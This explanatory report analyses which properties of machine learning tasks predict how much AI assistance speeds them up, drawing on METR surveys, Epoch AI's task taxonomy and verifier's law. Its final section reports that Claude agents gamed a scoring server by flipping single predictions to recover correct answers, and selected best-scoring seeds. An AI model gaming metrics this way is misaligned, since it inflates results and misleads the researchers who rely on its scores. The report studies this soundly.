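# Task properties that predict where AI assistance speeds up machine learning work

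## What a speedup is and the five task properties

In machine learning (ML), programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Language models, for example, learn from very large amounts of text to write prose and computer code. ML researchers now use language models to help build the next ones, but the help is very uneven. AI may cut an afternoon of coding to half an hour, while deciding what to code takes as long as before. Five properties of a task are usually proposed to explain this: how easily someone can check the result, how soon feedback arrives, how self-contained the context is, how well training data cover the work, and how much the work depends on judgment that nobody can write down.

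### What researchers do, and what AI does for them

A researcher might suspect that a model would get better at arithmetic if it were trained on easy problems before hard ones. To test the idea, the researcher sorts the problems, writes a data loader (the code that feeds examples to the model) and starts a training run, in which a cluster of computers spends hours or weeks adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit the data. Someone has to watch the run because runs can crash. The researcher then scores the new model on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems marked in a fixed way, works out whether a two-point gain is an improvement or luck, tells colleagues, and picks the next thing to try. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides this kind of work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

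Researchers use language models as chat assistants, which answer a person's questions, or as agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, describes agents as also able to use tools, inspect files, run commands and change things over many steps. For example, a chat assistant can suggest a fix for a crashing data loader, while a coding agent can apply the fix, rerun the loader, read the new error and try again. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the coding agents that appear most often in the evidence.

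Academics who use chat use it mostly for reading and writing. These tasks made up over half of the average scientist's messages in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. People use agents more for building software. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, 55% used its model Claude for debugging every day and 37% used it daily for implementing new features, while high-level design and planning was one of the less frequent uses. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people make most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

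OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running delegated work for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what those agents wrote.

### Four measures of acceleration

People who say that AI has made research faster may mean any of four quantities, and one can be large while another is small.

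The speedup on a task is the time the task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 2 means the task takes half as long with AI, and a speedup below 1 is a slowdown. The unaided success rate is the share of delegated tasks that an agent completes correctly without human intervention. A high success rate does not guarantee a speedup, because an agent that gets nine jobs in ten right still slows a person down if each job takes them three minutes to do and five to check. Value uplift is how much more valuable a person's total output is with AI. Overall research progress is how fast AI models improve, which depends on computing power as well as people.

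Gains in speed and value differ because people change what they do once some tasks take less time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, illustrates this with an imaginary software engineer. Before AI, the engineer produces four documents and four pull requests (packaged changes to a shared codebase) in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

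The size of the speedup depends on which day's work is measured. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work takes eight hours but would previously have taken twelve, a speedup of 1.5. The gain in value lies between these two figures. If a day's value is the square root of (documents × pull requests), a simple way to represent the engineer's need for some of both, then value has increased by a factor of 1.41.

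In that example, the three numbers are so close that the choice between them hardly matters. They differ more when AI helps a lot with one kind of work and not at all with another. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one. The speedup on the old mix of work is then 1.67, the value uplift is 2.24, and the speedup on the new mix is 3. METR's ordering, with value uplift in the middle, requires that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. These are demanding conditions, and METR accepts that the order could reverse in practice.

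The extreme case is what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, and their examples included interactive data dashboards. A dashboard that takes an hour instead of a week shows an enormous speedup, but it may add very little to the project.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

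Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers both questions. Academics and PhD students were the largest group, with 129 people, followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71) and people who had founded or managed something (48). The median respondent reported a 3x change in speed. METR worded the value question in three ways. The first was how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, the second was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement, and the third was about the fraction of the value. The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

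METR had expected the value figure to be lower than the speed figure, and was surprised that the gap was not bigger. It gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of the week is unchanged, so the speed figure is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9, even though the academic's research has gained only a small website.

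METR gives several reasons why neither number is reliable. The answers are self-reports that require respondents to imagine working without AI, and in METR's early 2025 randomised trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the lowest value gains of any subgroup. They may be better calibrated, they may be overcorrecting, or they may do different work; METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. METR also used a convenience sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Those who did may have unusual views about AI.

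METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed a tenfold or greater gain on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more made claims that did not fit what METR knew about the agents. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive quantity of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

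The gap between speed and value is probably more trustworthy than either figure. The same people gave both answers, so a general tendency to overrate AI should inflate both, and the gap is in the direction we would expect from the engineer's example. Logs of actual work have the same problem as the speed question. In METR (2026), an analysis of Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff, estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The analyst treated these estimates as a soft upper bound on the real gain because the transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent. Randomised trials should settle the matter, but they have become hard to run because 30% to 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

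### From a faster researcher to faster research

There is also a gap between how much researchers produce and how fast AI improves. Kwa (2026) is an estimate by a METR researcher, and some METR colleagues disagree with it. It starts from Anthropic's published figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. Under a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas, which raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results), eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output per person.

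Research progress also depends on computing power. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute held fixed, 2.8 times the labour then gives about 1.8 times the progress. So a company could truthfully report a speedup of 8x, 2.8x or 1.8x for the same quarter, depending on what it measured.

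The assumptions behind the 2.8 are uncertain. It falls to around 2 if AI code takes nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, which Kwa thinks possible, and rises if AI also helps with the non-coding half of the job. The shrinkage at each step is more certain, since it follows from AI speeding up some inputs and not others. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, and thinks the overall pace of progress probably lags behind counts of code and experiments. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a 900-fold increase in the thinking that goes into AI research. The interviewers concluded that computing power for experiments would likely still be a bottleneck.

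### Where the time goes in a delegated task

The speedup on a single task is the one measure simple enough to take apart. A person who hands a task to an agent still spends time on it. They have to explain what they want, check what comes back and, when the agent has failed, do the job again themselves. On average:

human time with AI = s + v + (1 − p) × r

speedup = h ÷ (s + v + (1 − p) × r)

Suppose the task is to write and test a data loader for a new dataset, half a day's work by hand.

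| Symbol | Meaning | Base example |
|---|---|---|
| h | human time without AI | 240 minutes |
| s | time to specify the task for the agent | 20 minutes |
| v | time to check the result | 25 minutes |
| p | unaided success rate | 0.5 |
| r | time to redo the task after a failure | 240 minutes |

The human time with AI is 20 + 25 + 0.5 × 240 = 165 minutes, and the speedup is 240 ÷ 165, or about 1.45.

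No single attempt at this task has a speedup of 1.45, because that figure averages over successes and failures. Half the time the agent succeeds and the person is done after 45 minutes, more than five times faster than by hand. The other half of the time, the person spends 45 minutes finding out that the agent has failed and then four hours doing the work by hand. That takes 285 minutes in all, longer than if they had never used the agent. This may be part of why people find it hard to say how much AI helps them.

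When a failure means starting from scratch (r = h), delegation saves time only if p × h is greater than s + v, which here requires a success rate above about 19%. Even if explaining and checking took no time, the success rate would limit the speedup to 1 ÷ (1 − p), or 2 when p = 0.5.

These numbers are illustrative, but the success rate is plausible. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimated a 46% success rate for research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026. Assuming that the person starts from scratch is somewhat pessimistic, since they can often rescue a failing attempt with a hint or two, and r is then much smaller than h.

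The 165-minute figure optimistically assumes that checking catches every failure. If a 25-minute review misses a data loader bug that silently drops a tenth of the examples, the bug spoils every experiment that uses the loader, and the figure doesn't include any of that lost work.

### The five properties

Verifiability is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can tell whether a result is right. It affects v. One Anthropic engineer called Claude amazing "for everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Verifiability also affects p, because companies train models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts many problems and an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, determines which attempts earn a reward, so models get the most practice on work that can be checked automatically.

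Feedback delay is the wait between making a change and learning whether it worked. It can be seconds for a software test or days for a training run. A three-day run takes three days whether a person or an agent wrote the code for it. The wait adds to elapsed time, the calendar time from start to finish, but not to the sum above, because it takes none of the researcher's working minutes.

A task has self-contained context when the files and instructions the AI can read contain everything needed to do it. Otherwise somebody has to supply the rest, which raises s, or leave it out and accept a lower p. Another Anthropic engineer called this the "cold start problem". Claude lacked much of what the engineer knew about how the team's code worked, and doing the job themselves was often quicker than writing all of that down.

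Training data coverage is how much work of the same kind the model's training data contains. It affects p. A data loader in a popular programming language resembles thousands of public examples, whereas code for a company's in-house hardware may resemble nothing outside the company.

Tacit judgment is skill that people use reliably but cannot fully put into words. The most important example in ML is research taste, the ability to pick experiments that turn out to be worth running. Tasks that need tacit judgment have a higher s, because people cannot specify what they cannot articulate, and a higher v, because only someone with the skill can check the work. A security engineer at Anthropic described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior might suggest and only an experienced colleague would recognize as a problem. If the model also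 lacks the skill, p falls. A poor speedup on such a task could therefore come from s, v or p, and you can't tell which from the total time alone.

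## Dividing ML research into tasks and rating them

The five properties describe single tasks, and an ML research project contains dozens of tasks. How someone divides the project into tasks affects the prediction, because a large task usually has some parts that AI does well and others that it does badly. Labour economists ran into this problem when they tried to estimate which jobs AI would change.

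### How economists rate tasks

Most studies of AI's effect on work start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of more than 900 occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 such studies and found that 16 used it. Researchers typically take an occupation's list of tasks, rate how far AI could do or help with each task, and combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. Some researchers give central tasks more weight. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), for example, uses the importance scores that O\*NET collects from survey respondents.

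Rating the tasks requires a rubric, and in 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed one for judging whether a task is suitable for machine learning. A task is more suitable if it turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, if large digital datasets of examples exist or could be created, if it has clear feedback and measurable goals, and if it doesn't require long chains of reasoning that draw on varied background knowledge. Their other criteria are tolerance for errors, the need to explain decisions, how quickly the thing to be learned changes, and physical dexterity.

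Several of these questions closely resemble feedback delay, self-contained context and training data coverage. But Brynjolfsson and Mitchell were considering programs trained for one job on their own dataset. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of code, so it can be asked for a data loader without anyone first collecting a dataset of them. Long chains of reasoning no longer rule a task out either. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) reports that by March 2026 language models had reached 38% on the research-level problems of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

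Tyna Eloundou and colleagues proposed a simpler test in 2023, built around time. Their exposure rubric has three classes:

- E1: a language model alone could at least halve the time a worker needs for the task, with no loss of quality.
- E2: a language model alone could not do this, but a model with extra software built around it could.
- E0: neither could.

The data loader from the worked example has a speedup of 1.45, below the 2 that this test requires, so it counts as E0. If the unaided success rate p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and everything else stays the same, the human time with AI falls from 165 minutes to 20 + 25 + 0.3 × 240 = 117 minutes, and the speedup rises to 2.05. The data loader then moves to E2, since a coding agent is a language model with software around it. The label changes at a success rate of about 69%, so a modest improvement in the agent can change a task's label even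 though the task is the same. The label also doesn't distinguish a speedup of 2.05 from one of 20.

### Why O\*NET's tasks are too broad

The O\*NET occupation closest to a researcher at a leading AI company is probably "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. Epoch AI points out that the first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

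Raters using either rubric could score a task like that very differently, because it has more than one correct reading. A rater who pictures a crashing data loader will say that feedback is clear, examples are plentiful and AI could halve the time, while one who pictures a team deciding whether a new model architecture deserves a month of computing will say the opposite. Epoch AI sees the same problem in nearly all the other O\*NET tasks, though it accepts that a database of the whole US economy could hardly describe such a small, new job in more detail.

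Tasks outside computing have the same problem. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give the example of "diagnose and repair heating systems", which combines reasoning with manual work. They use O\*NET's list of more detailed activities to split 18,796 tasks into 23,850 units. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) break O\*NET's tasks into 15,989 "atomic activities", each with a verb and an object, such as "select method". They arrange these in family trees and assume that if AI can help with a general activity, it can probably help with more specialized versions too, unless there is evidence of an exception.

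That assumption would have many exceptions in ML research. Choosing a file format and choosing the next experiment are both selection tasks, but only the second depends much on research taste. Dividing the list more finely helps only if it separates work that AI does well from work that it does badly.

### Epoch AI's taxonomy

In Epoch AI's proposal of June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho split a task if it could be divided into subtasks that AI would plausibly automate at very different times. They also divided tasks more finely if the tasks seemed to need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

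The resulting list has more than sixty tasks, grouped under the six phases from "decide" to "communicate". Each phase has subcategories that contain the individual tasks. The "run" phase, for instance, covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of computers healthy, and keeping the systems that serve models to users reliable.

The researchers considered organizing the list by stage of model development instead, with separate headings for initial training, later training and use. They decided against it because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would fit under several headings and others under none.

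They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional convenience, such as looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Real help with parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the work, under close direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
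| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

This scale mainly describes who does the work, whereas Eloundou and colleagues' classes describe how much time a worker could save, so the two ratings can differ. For example, an agent that writes most of a data loader from a short request is working at level 4, even if it fails half the time and the average speedup is only 1.45.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, reports the development team's ratings of its own work on a similar scale. At L2, AI follows workflows that people have laid down, and people handle the exceptions. At L4, AI works independently towards objectives that people have set, and at L5 it also finds research objectives. The team agreed on L4 for experimentation and monitoring and for deployment engineering. It gave L2 to designing model architectures and to designing learning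 algorithms, and no individual rating for either was above L3. It gave L3 to the other seven tasks.

This is one team's opinion of its own project, but the researchers interviewed two years earlier for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) also thought engineering tasks were easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The level of automation has presumably risen a great deal since then, while the ranking has stayed much the same.

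### Rating the test of a new optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that determines how a model's internal numbers change at each step of training. Suppose a researcher reads about a new one and wants to know whether the team should adopt it. Testing it involves at least six tasks that AI might take over at different times. The ratings here are illustrative and assume a team with good coding agents in late 2026.

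| Task | Phase | Exposure class | Automation (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the optimiser is worth testing | Decide | E0 | 1 |
| Choose the baseline, model sizes and tuning budget | Design | E0 | 2 |
| Write the optimiser and its software tests | Build | E1 | 4 |
| Launch the training runs and watch for crashes | Run | E2 | 3 |
| Tabulate and plot the results | Analyse | E1 | 4 |
| Judge whether the gain is real and will last at larger scale | Analyse | E0 | 2 |

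Writing the optimiser is E1 because a chat assistant could do it from a published description. Watching the runs is E2 because the model needs software that connects it to the cluster. The two analysis tasks show why Epoch AI's splitting rule is useful. If they were rated together as "analyse the results", they would probably get a 3, which is wrong for both.

The automation scale also separates two tasks that fall in the same exposure class. AI contributes more to the design than to the initial decision, because it can suggest baselines and point out a forgotten setting. It doesn't halve the time for either task, so both are E0.

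Three of the six tasks are exposed. If all six took equal time and AI exactly halved the time for those three, the whole test would take three quarters as long as before, a speedup of 1.33. Even if AI reduced the time for those three to zero, the speedup would be only 2. The tasks actually take very different amounts of time, so predicting a speedup also requires knowing how long each one takes, which a list of rated tasks doesn't include.

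Averages can mislead outsiders too. The mean automation rating in the table is about 2.7, but a project with every task near the middle of the scale could have the same mean. Anthropic has published automation levels only as aggregate shares. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that these shares could hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, and recommends publishing levels for each category of task, as OpenAI already does for success rates.

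### How ratings go wrong

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. In the optimiser example, a researcher who has worked with optimisers for years might give the design task a 1, because they would have thought of all the AI's suggestions anyway. A newcomer might give it a 3. *ZGCM-1* uses ratings reached by consensus. This produces a single number, but that number can still be wrong, particularly if all the raters have used the same tools on the same project.

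Ratings also go out of date quickly. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script (code that trains an existing model further). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 from the change of model alone. This was a small test of a method on one task, but the speedup is close to the factor of 2 that separates an exposed task from an unexposed one, and it is in addition to any speedup from the older model.

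When Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, it failed at all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye later tested a wider range of Epoch's regular work in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), and the leading models scored 65% on average. The tasks differed, so the two results don't measure a trend, but anyone still relying on the first would badly underestimate the models in the second.

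Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga had three language models classify all 23,850 of their units, and put the cost of a full rerun at under $100. That makes it practical to re-rate the list often, although several models could easily make the same mistakes about what AI can do.

A task list can also leave out work that people do. Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations for a project called TaskNet and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*. Adding missing tasks can change an occupation's exposure score. The interviews had gaps too, matching only 75% of the tasks that O\*NET does list, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). Epoch AI based its taxonomy on a literature review and brainstorming, so the taxonomy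 probably has similar gaps, which Epoch AI asks readers to report.

Some tasks may disappear before AI learns to do them well. Epoch AI's example is the memo that summarizes an experiment's key takeaways. People need such memos, but AI systems might pass on what they have learned in some other way. A low rating for memo writing would then wrongly suggest a remaining obstacle. AI might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and a list of human tasks would then miss most of what was happening.

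New tasks also appear when people use AI. Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output. A task list written before people used AI would omit that checking, even though it is the v in the speedup formula.

### Exposure scores and actual use

Exposure scores predict where AI could save time, and several recent studies have compared these predictions with what workers do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using four waves of a national US survey between August 2025 and May 2026. The survey showed workers the ten most important O\*NET tasks for their occupation. Workers marked the tasks they regularly did, then the ones for which they used generative AI.

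The exposure scores explained 7% to 44% of the variation in AI use across tasks and 5% to 53% across occupations, depending on the measure. Clerical and administrative workers used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. People whose work gives them a lot of autonomy used it more than predicted. They face fewer barriers and may have more to gain from producing more. ML researchers have plenty of autonomy and technical skill, so scores built for the whole economy may understate how much they use AI.

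Other comparisons rely on records of conversations with chatbots. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) compares Eloundou and colleagues' labels with records of Claude use. Of 872 occupations, 93% had at least one exposed task and 64% had at least one task that people were using Claude for. Because one task is enough to count an occupation, these figures can make the labels and recorded use seem to agree more closely than they do. Of the 17,925 task-occupation pairs, only 2,347, or 13%, had any recorded use.

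The gap is also wide in computing. Massenkoff and McCrory, cited by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while observed use of Claude covered 33%. Physical work explains little of the difference. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga classify 90% of the tasks in these occupations as within AI's cognitive reach, and the figure is still 84% after removing those that require some contact with the physical world.

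Some of the gap comes from the way researchers measure use. Claude's records leave out everyone who does the same task with a competing product. Bick and colleagues also found that the records are hard to match to tasks, because whoever classifies a conversation usually doesn't know the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", though only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that includes this task. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. A score that matches one of these sources well could therefore match another badly.

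How often people use AI also doesn't show how much it helps them, since someone may use it for a task every day and save five minutes, or use it once and save a week. Within most tasks in the survey, fewer than half of the workers used AI at all, so people with the same task, and therefore the same exposure score, often differed in whether they used it.

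## How cheaply the result can be checked

A researcher can check a new data loader by reading the code to work out how it would handle an empty file, a duplicated row or a short final batch, or by running it on a dataset of known size and counting what comes out. Careful reading may take as long as writing the loader did, while counting takes seconds and a coding agent can do it without help.

### Why cheap checking helps twice

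A quick check first helps the company that trains the model. During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, tests can grade a hundred versions of the same function without anyone reading them, and training then makes the model more likely to write versions like those that passed. The company can repeat this for very many problems. It can also use the tests to compare training methods and keep the one that produces the better model.

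The check also lets an agent correct its own mistakes. Suppose an agent writes the loader, runs it on 10,000 examples and gets 9,984 back. It looks for the missing 16, finds that the code drops an incomplete final batch, fixes this and counts again. The mistake takes none of the researcher's time. Without the count, the agent might have handed over the faulty version.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt says he had not properly considered that easy checking helps at both of these levels. An agent can write its own tests and then use a huge amount of compute to improve its work against them, so a bad decision along the way does little lasting harm. This works best when a failed test makes it clear what to fix, when good enough tests aren't hard to write, and when running them takes little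 compute.

The number of retries can be large. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts at reducing deceptive behaviour in one small model. Its best method performed 20% better than the best proposal from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours. But the humans couldn't revise their proposals after submitting them, so the result may owe as much to the number of attempts as to the quality of Claude's ideas. Anthropic doesn't treat it as a direct comparison.

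In the speedup formula, retrying raises p just as training does, and neither uses the researcher's working time.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei stated the training half of this argument as a rule, verifier's law. He argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify. The ML examples here are illustrative.

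| Condition | Meaning | ML task that meets it | ML task that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which solutions are good | Making a loader return every example exactly once | Making a chatbot's tone warmer |
| Fast | A check takes a few seconds | Fixing a function that has software tests | Finding an optimiser that still helps in a month-long run |
| Scalable | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Trying a thousand prompts on a short benchmark | Writing research proposals that a senior colleague must read |
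| Low noise | The check closely tracks real quality | Solving maths problems with known answers | Finding a training change worth half a point on a small benchmark |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank solutions from worse to better | Making a piece of code run faster | Fixing a crash, where the code either crashes or doesn't |

The last condition matters least in practice. Most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, but Wei points out that averaging over many questions produces a score that can rise gradually.

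Wei's evidence is that most proposed benchmarks were easy to verify, and AI has gone on to solve them. He also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because the history of benchmarks shows that AI gets good at easy-to-check tasks but includes few hard-to-check ones for comparison. Wei also offers no scale for verifiability, so his claim that ease of training is "proportional" to it can only be loose.

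The law is more useful as a guide to preparing a task. Wei observes that checking code by reading it is tedious, whereas running it against thorough tests is quick. He says some data processing programs take as long to verify as to write. A data loader is one such program, so how easy it is to check depends largely on whether someone has already written the tests.

His best public example of the law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem and keeps improving the ones that score well. It can search for the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, for example. The answer doesn't need to help with any other problem, because the hexagon was the goal. ML researchers usually want something more general. A training method that raises the score on one benchmark and helps with nothing else has failed, even though it passes the check.

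### Tasks that an agent can check itself

Greenblatt sorts tasks by who can check them:

- **The agent can check its own work cheaply.** An example is making a function faster without changing its output.
- **The developer can check the answer in training or evaluation, but the agent can't check it while working.** An example is predicting which of two training recipes will do better at large scale, when the company has already run both and kept the results from the agent.
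- **The answer is harder to check for everyone.** An example is deciding whether a line of research deserves a year of work.

He thinks the gap between the first two groups is much larger than the gap between the last two. If he is right, most of the benefit of easy checking comes from letting the agent test its work and try again. Verifier's law, which is about training, would then describe the smaller part of the effect. He bases this judgment on heavy use of the models and gives no measurement of either gap.

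Greenblatt treats the need for new ideas as a separate dimension from ease of checking. A sorting algorithm is easy to time and to test for correctness, but a fundamentally faster one requires a new idea, and small corrections to the old algorithm may never produce it. He says software that runs on many machines at once or relies on clever algorithms is harder to build step by step. Building much other software means working through a long list of separate tasks, which suits an agent that works by trial and error.

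He tentatively estimated that public models in March 2026 had a time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model would complete in half of its attempts. That estimate was about 20 times the horizon on METR's mix of tasks, whereas he had expected it to be about four times. He thought the horizon for 90% success was much shorter.

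Part of his evidence comes from two software projects that he ran almost entirely with agents. He estimated that each would take people 3 to 30 person-years, and that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, the agents beat or nearly beat a large commercial software product in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. In the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent.

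Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents, much of it reusable. He also had to remind them which metrics mattered, nudge them to keep going when they stopped early, and tell them to clean up their code, which was still of low quality. He hasn't named the two projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates, and what counts as "useful work" is largely his judgment. Still, the agents were weak on priorities and code quality, which are hard to write tests for. This suggests that ease of checking mattered. With the same setup, the agents made at most a little over a week's progress on a hard AI research task.

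Greenblatt thinks that not much current AI research is both easy to check and free of any need for new ideas. The work that qualifies includes:

- writing a fast version of an experiment or a model architecture from a precise specification, since the agent can compare its output at small scale with a slow version that is known to be correct
- building or speeding up internal tools with a clear specification
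- some cheap experiments, especially with prompts and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work), where a good benchmark already exists
- making some applications of AI more efficient

He is unsure about collecting and processing data. He is also unsure about building reinforcement learning environments, because it isn't easy to tell whether an environment is reasonable, and nobody knows how much harm a batch of flawed ones would do.

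For many parts of a full-scale training run, the only way to confirm that the run still works after a speedup is an expensive experiment, and some changes that save time also alter what the model learns. Most other ML research at AI companies either has expensive tests or needs taste to choose the experiment and interpret the result. Greenblatt therefore expects excellent performance on tasks that have cheap tests and need little taste to give a moderate speedup, after which companies would quickly run into another bottleneck.

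### Code that passes its tests and still isn't usable

Tests cover only what someone thought to test. In August 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had originally spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which the agent had not seen, 38% of the time.

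METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand to see whether they could be merged into the project's shared codebase without substantial further work. None could be. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of those four had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to read or maintain. One of the four also got the core function wrong.

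METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original work took. Delegation could still save time if explaining the task and reviewing the code took less than the remaining 52 minutes.

Four passing submissions is a very small sample, the model is now old, and METR used a basic agent. The two projects also have unusually strict standards because hundreds of people contribute to them. A researcher who writes a script to run twice and then delete may not care whether it has documentation, so the tests could be a better guide to whether that kind of code is good enough.

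A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), supports the main finding. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems graded by automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Across the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score.

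These figures allow for inconsistency among maintainers. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes in the sample, all of which the projects had merged, and METR measured the AI's results against that baseline. But the agents had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally respond to comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the share of rejections could be quite different now.

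Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this can happen because developers often write tests to confirm one particular change. METR found this problem in only one of a small sample of 27 problems, so on this benchmark the tests were much more likely to be too lenient than too strict.

Alperen Keles argues that people normally go beyond what a computer can check, because the choice of which facts to test is subjective. Two engineers testing the same system would probably write different tests. In the speedup formula, p should therefore be the share of results that the person can use. A pass rate from automatic tests will usually overestimate this share.

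### Agents that game the metric

Faults that tests miss in a human programmer's code are usually accidental. An agent that keeps trying to raise a score can end up systematically exploiting gaps in the tests, because anything that raises the score counts as progress. ML researchers call this reward hacking or metric gaming.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues saw a lot of it in an otherwise very successful project at Anthropic, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, many of which are wrong. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

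The agents couldn't see the correct answers to the test, but they could send predictions to a server and get a score back. Because each question had two possible answers, an agent could find the right one by changing its prediction for that question alone and checking whether the score went up. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained models from many random starting points, kept whichever scored best and used it to train the next generation.

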